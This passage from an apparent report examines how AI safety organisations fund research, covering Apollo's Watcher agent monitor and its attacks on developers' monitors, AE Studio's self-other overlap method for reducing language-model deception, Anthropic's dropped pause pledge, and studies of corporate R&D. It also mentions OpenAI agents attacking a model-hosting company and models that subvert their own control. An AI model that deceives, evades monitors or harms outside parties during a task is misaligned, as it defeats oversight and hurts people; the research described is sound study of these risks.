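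### Watcher

Apollo introduced Watcher in February 2026 with Tailscale, which makes software for private networks. Apollo said then that the tool could detect more than 20 kinds of failure, including instruction violations, deception and dangerous code execution. Watcher now has one part that checks an agent's actions as they happen and can block them, and another that searches past sessions for problems.

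Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and costs 3 to 5% of what the customer spends on agents. A customer whose agents take 50,000 harmless actions a month could still face up to 500 false alarms. These are Apollo's own figures for failures it knew to look for. They do not measure how well Watcher would catch an agent that was trying to deceive it, which is the ability that would have to transfer to AGI.

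The sales material supports part of the second reader's objection. In *Watcher is now self-serve*, Apollo tells developers that the tool leaves routine work alone so they can keep working quickly, and that its default settings draw on research into tens of thousands of real agent sessions and more than 40 kinds of failure. The company needs that research for the product and publishes some of it, so the product subsidizes public research in kind.

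In January, *Apollo's product vision* (2026) had set out the company's hope of moving from securing single agents to securing teams of agents, and then whole organisations made up of them. In such an organisation, a badly chosen incentive might teach the agents to hide their failures. That problem is much closer to the gap Apollo was founded to fill than detecting leaked passwords is, but this is a long-term plan, and Watcher's present customers need help with coding agents.

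Two AI developers have already built monitors of their own. Anthropic's "auto mode" decides whether its coding agent's next action should go ahead, and OpenAI has a comparable system, auto-review, for its agent Codex. Apollo attacked both in trials to find their weak points and is helping OpenAI fix what it found. A purely commercial rival would avoid this work, because Apollo's Watcher works with both companies' agents, and every weakness Apollo helps repair gives customers less reason to buy Watcher.

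So far Apollo has not obviously taken any of the sideways turns that Hobbhahn described. Its published lists for 2026 do not include training environments or tests of general ability for sale. Its move towards ordinary business customers comes closest, because any firm that uses coding agents could buy Watcher. But Apollo had announced that move in advance, saying it would begin with companies at the forefront of using AI agents and then adapt its tools for a broader market.

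### Working inside OpenAI

In October Apollo wrote that it was moving from attacking developers' monitors to embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work within an AI company while it trains and uses its models. It had argued for this a few weeks earlier in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). External testers had often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months, and the tests reveal little about the company's own safeguards. Apollo's main example was the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. The trouble began much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

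According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. They will check whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish reports and may explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. The pilot's question is close to Apollo's original one from 2023, but Apollo now has much better access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the pilot and called the partners credible, but pointed out that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

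Embedded evaluation also brings Apollo closer to the companies it assesses. Its conflict-of-interest rules require anyone with a financial interest in a developer to stay out of evaluations of that developer. These rules work well for an employee who owns shares, but they wouldn't help if Apollo as a whole came to depend on one developer's fees or goodwill. METR, a non-profit evaluator that is also taking part in OpenAI's pilot, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Apollo has described its own evaluations as having a growing market. If developers pay for them, the scheming research has a customer, but that customer has an interest in the results.

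### From "AGI safety tools" to "an AI security tool"

In July 2026 Apollo wrote on its About page that it was building "AGI safety tools" for monitoring and securing advanced AI agents. By late November the page instead described "an AI security tool". The new wording dropped the word "safety" and any mention of AGI, the reason for building the product. A reader could see this as a sign of drift.

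This wording is weak evidence. Apollo had already written in January that it wanted to make AI agents easier to "secure", and in May it compared Watcher to the software that companies use to manage staff computers and detect attacks on them. "An AI security tool" is a fair description of Watcher that a company's security team would understand. The mission statement on the same page still centred on scheming. A change to that statement would have been stronger evidence, especially if Apollo had stopped publishing papers on scheming at about the same time.

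The number of people on each side of the company would be better evidence than any wording, but it is hard to find. At least 27 people on a 2026 version of the page had the title "Member of Technical Staff". Apollo does sort its staff into groups, but one of them, "Monitoring & Product", includes both researchers who publish on how to monitor agents and engineers who build Watcher for customers. Even a full count would therefore not show how many people do work that nobody buys.

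## AE Studio: alignment research paid for by consulting profits

AE Studio is a Los Angeles consultancy that builds software for other companies and spends part of its profits on alignment research. Judd Rosenblatt founded it in 2016. Its clients have included Samsung, Walmart and Berkshire Hathaway, and its work ranges from pricing models for an airline to software that turns suppliers' invoices into accounting data. This is a simple cross-subsidy, because most of the paying customers have no stake in the research.

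### Who pays for the research team

AE Studio says on its home page that it has been "bootstrapped" (grown on its own revenue) since 2016 and has no outside investors. Its 2026 job notice, *AI Alignment TPM*, rules out private equity as well as venture capital. The company also builds its own businesses and once sold one "for millions of dollars".

In 2021 AE Studio began spending its profits on brain-computer interfaces, which connect a person's brain to a machine. It explained in December 2023 that it had hoped these devices would make people better at solving problems like alignment. It came to expect advanced AI too soon for that plan, so it put more of its effort into alignment itself, focusing on ideas that other researchers were neglecting.

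According to its *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, AE Studio had 160 people by mid-2026, 25 of them in the core alignment team, on US salaries of $180,000 to $240,000. *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* gives an outside estimate of 15 full-time staff. At the $250,000 a head used in earlier examples, 25 researchers would cost $6.25M a year. If 15% of consulting revenue were left after client costs, AE Studio would need sales of about $42M to cover them, or about $309,000 for each of its other 135 people. A consultancy could manage that, but it would be demanding, and profits may well not cover the whole team.

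AE Studio has also changed how it describes its funding. In September 2025 it called its research "self-funded and independent", but by November 2026 it was calling the team "Independent and grant-funded". The company now puts its own money into research through the AI Alignment Foundation, a non-profit it founded, according to another 2026 notice, *Alignment Scientist Engineer*. The foundation names the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the Amaranth Foundation and Anthropic among the funders of its work. AE Studio is also running a small exploratory project for DARPA, the American defence research agency. It lists these sources without giving each one's share.

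AE Studio runs its research much as it runs client projects. It thinks the field has more good ideas than people to test them, so an outside researcher supplies an idea and talks to the team about once a week, while AE Studio's engineers do the experiments. Many of these researchers work at Anthropic, universities or non-profits such as Redwood Research.

### Self-other overlap

AE Studio's best-documented project aims to make language models more honest by changing how they represent themselves and others. The idea came from neuroscience research showing that when people see someone in pain, their brains respond partly as if the pain were their own. This overlap is larger in extreme altruists and smaller in people with psychopathic traits, who are also more likely to deceive. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) describes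 an attempt to create a similar overlap inside a model.

Their main test was a short story in which the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds something cheap and the other something expensive, and only the model knows which is which. In the story, the model wants to steal the expensive object and keep it from others. Bob asks where the object is, and the researchers count it as deception if the model sends him to the wrong room.

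The training works like this:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in whom they concern. In one, the model plans to steal an item and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, at one chosen layer.
3. Average the squared differences between the two sets of numbers. With invented activations of 2, 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 1, 2 and 1 for the second, the squared differences are 1, 4 and 0, and the average is about 1.7.
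4. Adjust a small set of added weights to shrink that average, then repeat with other items and wordings.

The training never rewards an honest answer. The researchers hypothesized that a model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it handles a question about Bob as it would one about itself, it will tell Bob the truth. They trained three openly available models five times each, which took about 65 minutes in all on a single graphics processor, and tested each trained version on 250 examples. The last column shows scores out of ten on MT-Bench, a general test of how well a model answers questions.

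| Model (billions of parameters) | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After training | MT-Bench before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7) | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 (27) | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys (78) | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

The fall in deception is large, and asking alone for honesty did nothing. In a treasure-hunt story that was not part of their training, the two bigger models went from about 100% deceptive answers to none, but Mistral stayed at 99.7%. Another test checked whether the models could still tell themselves apart from Bob, by asking where Bob believed an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma 2 were always right, and CalmeRys was right 95% of the time.

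Carauleanu and colleagues also tried the method in a simple simulated game. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that does not know follows it. The researchers rewarded the blue agent for luring the red one to the wrong landmark, then trained it to have similar internal activity whether or not the red agent was nearby. Its behaviour came close to that of an agent that had never had a reason to deceive, even though the reward for luring was still there. But an agent that moves the same way with or without a follower cannot lure the follower to the wrong landmark, so overlap in this game may just mean ignoring the other agent rather than empathizing with it.

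The language-model results have weaknesses too. The story tells the model to keep the object from others, so a model that misleads Bob is following its instructions. That makes the test poor evidence about models that deceive people for aims of their own, which is what Apollo studies. The evidence for the mechanism is also mixed. In Gemma 2, the researchers' first measure of overlap did not change, although deception fell by 90 points. They found the expected change only when they measured a different set of layers, which was a reasonable place to look because these were attention layers, the kind they had trained. The starting rate of deception also seems unstable. In the workshop version of *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Mistral began at 95.2% deceptive answers, compared with 73.6% here, and ended at 15.9%.

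A larger problem is that a useful assistant needs to distinguish itself from its user. If a user asks it to protect her password, it must understand that she should know the password but it perhaps should not. The researchers accept that too much overlap could damage abilities like this. They kept the training narrow and proposed adding a penalty for lost ability when they scale up the training. They had not yet tested the method on realistic tasks or on models trained to hide bad behaviour until some trigger appears.

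No customer ordered this research. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, supported it with a grant and AE Studio added its own money, so consulting profits did not pay for all of it.

AE Studio began the project in 2023, and the AI Alignment Foundation still listed it as active in 2026, as did a profile of the company by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that August. By contrast, Conjecture gave up its early interpretability agenda about seven months after it launched. AE Studio has also added other subjects, with papers on the internal mechanics of text prediction and on what language models report about their own experience. Another is gradient routing, a way of training a model so that particular knowledge ends up in particular parts, which a developer can then switch off. Gradient routing looks the easiest of these projects to sell. The Pentagon's digital and AI office has assessed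 AE Studio's version as "awardable", which makes it eligible for a contract but does not award one.

### The negative alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, in money or lost performance, of making an AI system aligned. Suppose a model costs $100M to build and aligning it costs another $10M. The tax is 10%, and a developer in a hurry may refuse to pay it. But if aligning the model also makes it more useful, and customers pay $15M more for it, the developer comes out $5M ahead. AE Studio calls this a negative alignment tax in its 2024 post *The case for a negative alignment tax*. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* develops a similar idea, counting something as a tax if it hurts a company's bottom line over the next 3 to 12 months.

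The post's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce what they prefer. This training made GPT-4 less dangerous and far more useful than the raw model, and all the major laboratories adopted it. The post also cites a 2022 Anthropic result in which such training made small models somewhat less capable but improved large ones.

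One reader objected that training on human ratings improves both helpfulness and safety only because the raters reward both. If they rewarded helpfulness alone, the reader argued, the model would probably be at least as capable, so safety still involves some sacrifice. AE Studio's side replied that the capability gain was integral to the method, and pointed to laboratories that adopted it without caring much about alignment. Another reader observed that alignment research can make AI more useful on average while a safe system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio's side agreed, and said this was why they wanted techniques strong enough to draw developers towards safe systems. A third reader thought that training on human ratings makes matters worse by teaching models to avoid only the failures that people can recognise.

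AE Studio's flagship project has not so far shown a negative alignment tax, where alignment training makes a model more capable. After self-other overlap training, MT-Bench scores fell slightly, by about 5%, in the two larger models.

Even a true negative tax would solve only part of the funding problem. Developers would want to use the technique, but they would not have to pay whoever discovered it. Human feedback spread to every major laboratory because the method was public, which is the copying problem Arrow described. A team that looks for negative taxes, as *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* describes AE Studio doing, also has a reason to pass over work that makes AI safer without making it more capable. In its 2024 post, AE Studio is already less enthusiastic about corrigibility, but for a technical reason. It expects outside controls on a misaligned system to fail eventually.

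### The case for more startups

AE Studio has also urged others to start companies, in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*. Much of its case resembles the one Mawby and Landes made for BlueDot. AE Studio adds that founders should take on one small piece of the alignment problem and judge their progress by customers' opinions, though it acknowledges in a footnote that this puts a layer between founders and their real goal. It recommends consulting as training for people who are not ready to start a company, and hopes its own consulting will one day be mostly alignment work. It also announced a competition with $50,000 in seed funding for safety businesses.

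That hope has partly come true. Goodfire became a client in 2024, and the post thanks Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, for feedback. But Goodfire is funded mostly by venture capital, so AE Studio, which has no investors of its own, now gets some of its revenue from other companies' investors.

In the comments, one reader worried that founders would copy their funders' appetite for risk, even though a fund can survive 24 failures among 25 companies and a founder has only one company to lose. The reader also warned that when projects are chosen by a proxy for their value, the ones that score highest tend to disappoint. One of the post's writers agreed that safety startups might optimise for whatever appeals to investors, but replied that investors who care about safety tend to think further ahead, and that the few who existed at the time certainly did. The writer also suggested that safety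 startups hold small stakes in one another, so that founders could attempt important projects that were unlikely to succeed and still share in another startup's success.

Patient investors help, but a company that keeps raising money eventually needs new ones, as Conjecture found when its attempt to raise money from sympathetic backers largely failed. Shared stakes would spread the founders' risk but would not create a buyer for research that none of the companies can sell. Another commenter thought an alignment startup's most likely reward was being sold to a large developer desperate for expertise, and pointed out that this prospect discourages publishing everything. AE Studio has avoided these problems by taking no investment.

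### What a consulting margin can support

A hypothetical consultancy with $20M in annual revenue and a 15% margin has $3M to spend on research, enough for 12 researchers at $250,000 each. If competition pushes the margin down to 10%, it has only $2M and must cut four of them, even though it has lost no clients and is still profitable.

Losing a client does more damage. The firm spends $17M a year on client work. If a client worth $2M a year left and the firm kept its consultants while it looked for a replacement, revenue would fall 10%, from $20M to $18M, but profit would fall from $3M to $1M, cutting the research budget by two thirds. The owners could save some profit in good years to cover bad ones, but they would have to hire fewer researchers in the meantime.

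Growth is slow as well. To double its 12 researchers at the same margin, the firm would have to double its sales to $40M. Goodfire's $150M round would cover this firm's research for 50 years. (Anthropic also pays for safety research out of sales, but it sells frontier models and does so on a far larger scale.)

In return, nobody outside AE Studio can order it to change direction. It has no next funding round to prepare for and no fund waiting for an exit, so it can succeed as a small, steadily profitable company. A project like self-other overlap can run for years without leading to a product. But the owners can still change their minds, as they did about brain-computer interfaces, and researchers funded this way have no more formal protection from the owners than Conjecture's researchers had. Donating the money to a charity helps a little, because the owners cannot take it back as profit,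 but they can stop donating.

Grants make the research less dependent on consulting profits but more dependent on a few funders. AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered up to £1 million, but the institute told applicants that it was unlikely to run anything similar in 2026. Anthropic's support has a different drawback, because an AI developer may prefer research it can use.

AE Studio's consulting business grew from about 120 people in September 2025 to about 160 by June 2026. Its alignment team has therefore not yet been through a year in which the consultancy shrank, and AE Studio has not said how much of the team it would keep if that happened.

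## Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic: safety-founded companies that build their own models

AE Studio's research can grow only as fast as its consulting profits. Safe Superintelligence and Anthropic need more money than any consultancy could earn, because both set out to make AI safe by building advanced AI themselves. Researchers who had left OpenAI worried about its direction led the founding of both companies. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) went two years without a product, so it is a good test of how long investors will pay for research that earns nothing. Anthropic took in $33.2B in the first nine months of 2026, enough to pay for a great deal of research that no customer buys.

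### What Safe Superintelligence promised

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, another former OpenAI researcher, and Daniel Gross, an investor who had backed Conjecture. SSI announced a single goal and product, a safe superintelligence, and said its business model would insulate safety, security and progress "from short-term commercial pressures". It did not explain how, and Hetzner (2024) pointed out that the founders had not made clear how they would pay their bills and earn a return for investors.

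The founders also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Investors were therefore backing a company that intended to build the world's most powerful AI, with alignment research as part of that work. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Ilya Sutskever is starting Safe Superintelligence Inc* asked whether the founders objected only to short-term pressure and intended to profit immensely in the end. Investors probably understood the plan that way.

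SSI raised $1B and then $2B soon after it began, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, put the valuation in the second round at $30B, six times its valuation the previous September. Later reports put it at $32B. SSI had about 20 employees then, so investors valued it at roughly $1.5B per employee.

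In July 2026 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made what it called a "substantial investment" in SSI. Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture* cites a Bloomberg report of $5B. (The three amounts add up to $8B, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* gives a total of $7B.) SSI's 50 or so employees would cost about $12.5M a year at the $250,000 a head used in earlier examples, so most of the money must be for computing. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that SSI expects to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months. According to Globes, Nvidia will probably get its money back when SSI buys its processors. If so, Nvidia has a reason to invest even if SSI's research comes to little.

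### Two years of secret research

SSI published no research in its first two years, according to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), and its website had little more than a short mission statement and an invitation to apply. The Journal's sources said that SSI discouraged employees from mentioning it on LinkedIn and made job candidates lock their phones in a signal-blocking cage before interviews. In one of his few interviews, in November 2025, Sutskever argued that making models bigger still improves them but no longer produces fundamental leaps, and that their most basic weakness is that they generalise much worse than people do. His argument gives some idea of how he hopes to build a superintelligence, but very little of how he would make it safe.

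The secrecy makes sense commercially because competitors could copy an idea that investors value at $30B, which is the problem Arrow described. But outsiders have gained nothing from SSI's alignment research so far and cannot tell how much of it there is. Nvidia said it had unusual access to SSI's work before it invested, but it was evaluating SSI as an investment.

SSI's position on products has changed. In 2025 the Journal reported that the company would release nothing until it had developed superintelligence. In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns part of SSI, said publicly that the company would release its first model that month. It does not seem to have launched one publicly by late November. Globes, without naming a source, reported an estimate that some of the investors were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. If that is right, SSI's promised insulation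 from commercial pressure lasted about two years. Sutskever may also have had his own good reasons to release something earlier, such as finding out how people use it.

The rumours mostly concerned what the model could do. Today's language models stop learning when their training ends, so documents that users upload have no lasting effect on them. SSI was said to have built a model that updates its own weights as it reads. Experts told Globes that this should also make the model safer, but Globes added that it was far from certain SSI had built a safer model.

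Gross has left for Meta, according to Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*. Nvidia invested despite his departure and SSI's lack of publications. So investors will fund years of research without a product, at least when the founder has Sutskever's record. James Cham, a venture investor whose firm had not backed SSI, called it "super-high risk" and thought investors were attracted by the chance to be part of something that changes the world.

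By the arithmetic used for Goodfire, investors who bought into SSI at a $32B valuation would need the company to be worth $320B to make ten times their money. If it were valued at ten times revenue, it would need sales of $32B a year, roughly what Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. SSI's backers are therefore paying in advance for a product that could be enormous. Their willingness to wait is weak evidence that anyone would invest in a theory of corrigibility, which might never become a product.

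### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic began in 2021 with much the same idea and far less money. That May, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led its first big round, which raised $124M to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, Anthropic had about 40 people in April 2022, when it raised another $580M, mostly for the infrastructure needed to study increasingly powerful models. It released its assistant, Claude, in March 2023.

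Revenue that year was $41M. The figures after that, from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, show how quickly sales caught up with costs.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386M | $2.98B | $7.72 |
| 2025 | $4.59B | $8.06B | $1.76 |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29B | $693M | $0.04 |

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974M in the second quarter of 2026. It reported a net loss of $80.7B for the first half, but this was almost entirely an accounting effect of its own rising value. Third-quarter revenue was about $17B. On 19 November it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3B at a valuation of about $1.5T, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

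Until 2026, Anthropic's revenue from customers did not cover its costs, and investors paid for much of its safety research and other work. Profits from Claude could not have paid for research that nobody buys until the spring of 2026. Anthropic has therefore had only a few months to show that such a cross-subsidy works, although it is often cited as proof.

It can certainly afford one. If Anthropic employed 1,000 people on alignment and interpretability at $250,000 each, their salaries would come to $250M a year. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* puts spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $9B in the first half of 2026, so giving them 5% of the company's computing would cost about $900M a year. The total of about $1.15B would be under 3% of revenue at the rate of the first nine months, and about as much as Coefficient Giving expected to give in all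 of 2026. The headcount and the 5% are invented, and the company's totals for revenue, losses and computing do not separate safety research from the rest.

Some of the work is still public. Anthropic published the question decomposition study described earlier, and any rival can use the result, so it is a clear example of research without a buyer. Anthropic also has its own interpretability team, put $1M into Goodfire, and helps fund the alignment work AE Studio does through its foundation. In its prospectus, it committed $200M to studying AI's economic effects with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. This isn't alignment research, but nobody will buy it either, and the commitment is more than six times what FAR.AI raised in 2025.

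When Anthropic went public, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company would keep investing in alignment and interpretability and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic had changed its most important safety promise nine months earlier.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the central commitment was to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

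Suppose tests suggest that Anthropic's next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and the filters meant to block such requests still fail too often. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic would have had to stop until the filters worked. Under version 3.0, it has not promised to stop if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. It has promised to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", regular Risk Reports and external review. Outsiders may therefore learn more about the danger than before, but Anthropic has more freedom to proceed despite it.

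Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its safety pledge was that risk depends on what every leading developer does, so one company that stops alone achieves little. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes its argument that if responsible developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Chief science officer Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He also thought the old policy had fallen behind the technology, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

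Holden Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, stressing that he was not speaking for Anthropic. He said the company had always been able to revise the policy. Anthropic had even warned in the policy that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Karnofsky admitted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself. A commenter quoted an earlier essay on such commitments, stating that a developer would delay if safeguards were not ready. The commenter accepted that the essay did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but thought it would be odd to read it as "we will delay unless others don't".

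Karnofsky is right about the pledge's wording, but people did take it to mean what the reader says. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by pausing. If the pledge lapses then, it restrains the company mainly when the company least needs restraint. Anthropic's argument is still serious, because if one developer pauses, its customers might just move to a less careful one. But a pause would also prevent Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model of its own, and that benefit doesn't depend on what other developers do.

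This is the strongest evidence of commercial pressure on Anthropic, because its own executives gave competition as the reason. It tells us more about the influence of safety research than about its budget. Under the original policy, a team that had not yet found adequate safeguards could hold up a product worth billions. Under version 3.0, the same team has more to report and less power to stop anything, even if Anthropic doubles the team's staff.

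Amodei has since argued for slowing down. In a September essay quoted in Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026), he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. On the day of the listing, he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident of safety. That sounds close to the pledge Anthropic had dropped. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The prospectus is probably a better guide than a speech, because investors can sue over it.

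### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that also created a Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that pay nothing but generally allow it to elect and remove a majority of the directors. By comparison, Apollo's mission director has one vote out of three.

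The seven founders separately control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors therefore cannot outvote them, which protects research from shareholders as long as the founders want to protect it. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, and that the trust will run Anthropic only once enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its newest member, Ben Bernanke, is an economist who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

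The trust influences Anthropic by choosing directors, so it has no direct say over research spending. The board approved the new scaling policy unanimously, so any directors the trust had chosen voted for it too. They may well have been persuaded by the argument about competitors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public purpose, but the offering sold above its expected price range. Investors either did not mind the safety commitments or did not expect them to cost much.

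### Is the research worth faster AI development?

Anthropic's critics say that it pays for safety research by speeding up the AI development it was founded to make safe. Conjecture's critics had feared the same thing on a smaller scale. Anthropic earns its revenue by selling models more capable than its rivals', and each new Claude pushes those rivals to move faster. Mowshowitz reports that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company says it will lose to competitors if it fails at this. He puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800B.

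Anthropic's supporters can point to times when it gave up business. It opposed the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the US government moved to restrict its government work. In April 2026 it initially limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic's researchers can also study the most capable models during training, which few non-profits can do at any price.

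The argument that Anthropic used for its policy change applies to its existence as well. If OpenAI, Google and others would have built the same systems at nearly the same speed, Anthropic's research is almost pure gain. If its competition brought dangerous systems forward, every other alignment researcher lost working time as a result. Suppose there are 2,000 such researchers elsewhere, and Anthropic employs 500 more for four years. It adds 2,000 years of work. Bringing critical systems forward by 12 months would cost the others the same 2,000 years, and a shift of three months would cost 500. (All these numbers are invented.)

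Several things would move the break-even point. Some of Anthropic's researchers would have done alignment work elsewhere, so it adds fewer researchers to the field than it employs. A year spent studying a very capable model may be worth more than several spent on weak ones, which favours Anthropic. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, which would make losing time more harmful. Nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, so people who agree about the value of its research can still disagree about whether it outweighs the lost time.

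Anthropic is a less useful example for other founders than its size suggests. It has raised $141.1B, and SSI has needed billions before releasing anything. A company the size of Apollo or Conjecture could not copy either of them without first deciding to build frontier models, which many alignment researchers want to avoid.

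## What studies of other science-based companies found

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and the effect on its research won't be clear for years. Economists have already studied thousands of older companies that went through similar changes. These studies are not about AI safety, but their samples are large enough to distinguish a general pattern from one founder's choices.

### After a company lists

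In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012), Stanford finance researcher Shai Bernstein studied whether companies invent less after an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. He compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list but withdrew for reasons unrelated to their inventions. Comparing the same company before and after its IPO could mislead, because companies may choose to list just after a breakthrough, which would make their later inventions look worse.

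*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) used stock market swings to isolate the effect of listing. After a company files to go public, its bankers spend some weeks sounding out investors. If the NASDAQ index falls in those weeks, the company is more likely to withdraw. Of two similar companies, one can therefore list while the other stays private because it filed just before the market fell.

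The average quality of a company's patents, measured by how often they were cited, fell by about 40% in the five years after it went public, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Patent quality held up better at companies that stayed private. Skilled inventors left the companies that went public, and those who remained became less productive. These companies made up part of the loss by using the money they had raised to hire other inventors and to buy inventions, mostly from private firms.

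The study's main weakness is that it relies on patents, which leave out unpatented work, including most alignment research. Almost a third of the abandoned listings between 1985 and 2003 were in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst, so that year has a lot of influence on the results. Bernstein also points out that he studied only what happens after a listing. The hope of an IPO may be why investors backed some of these companies.

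For Anthropic, the loss of inventors is probably the more worrying result. Its founders hold enough votes to resist shareholders who want quicker profits, but researchers may still leave once they can sell their shares. The study is more encouraging for a startup like Goodfire, since it suggests that large companies whose own research is weakening will pay for research done elsewhere.

### Why large companies publish less science

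Buying research from outside may also explain a longer trend. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi asked whether large American companies had withdrawn from science and whether science had become less valuable to them. They studied 4,068 listed companies that did research and held at least one patent, and collected the 452,297 scientific articles their employees wrote or co-wrote between 1980 and 2006. They compared each company's publications and patents with its stock-market value and, if another company bought it, the purchase price.

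Companies in a range of industries published less research. Some of the decline came from newer companies that had never published much, but companies with established research programmes also cut back markedly, most of all on high-quality publications. Investors and acquirers came to value companies' science less, while the value they put on patents held steady. Across the economy, basic and applied research fell from 28% of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009, according to official figures cited by Arora and colleagues.

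Companies' inventions drew on science as much as before, and the science they drew on was no older, but on this reading a company gained less from doing the research itself. Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto invented the graphical user interface, but Apple and Microsoft made the money from it. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the study, linked the decline to globalisation and to companies narrowing their range of business. Nelson's argument about diversified firms would predict the second link.

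The chief weakness of this evidence is that companies may publish less because they are keeping their research secret, not because they have stopped doing it. Arora and colleagues think a change in publishing habits is unlikely to be the main cause, though they cannot rule it out. Secrecy is a much more likely explanation for an AI company like Safe Superintelligence.

The study also describes how universities came to specialise in research, while small startups turn promising findings into inventions and large companies develop and sell the products. In a survey that Arora and colleagues cite, 49% of innovating firms said their most important new product had come from outside. Startups in this system are not expected to do research that no customer pays for, but Conjecture was trying to do the kind of research left to universities with a startup's funding.

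### Treatments that take too long to test

In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) studied the time lag that Nelson thought would put companies off basic research. Its effect is hard to measure because a project that nobody started leaves no record. They got around this by looking at cancer drugs. American regulators usually want proof that a cancer drug makes patients live longer, so trials take longer when the patients are healthier.

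Two prostate cancer trials from 2011 show how large the difference can be. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for a 3-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread through the body. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for an 18-year trial of a treatment for cancer that had not spread.

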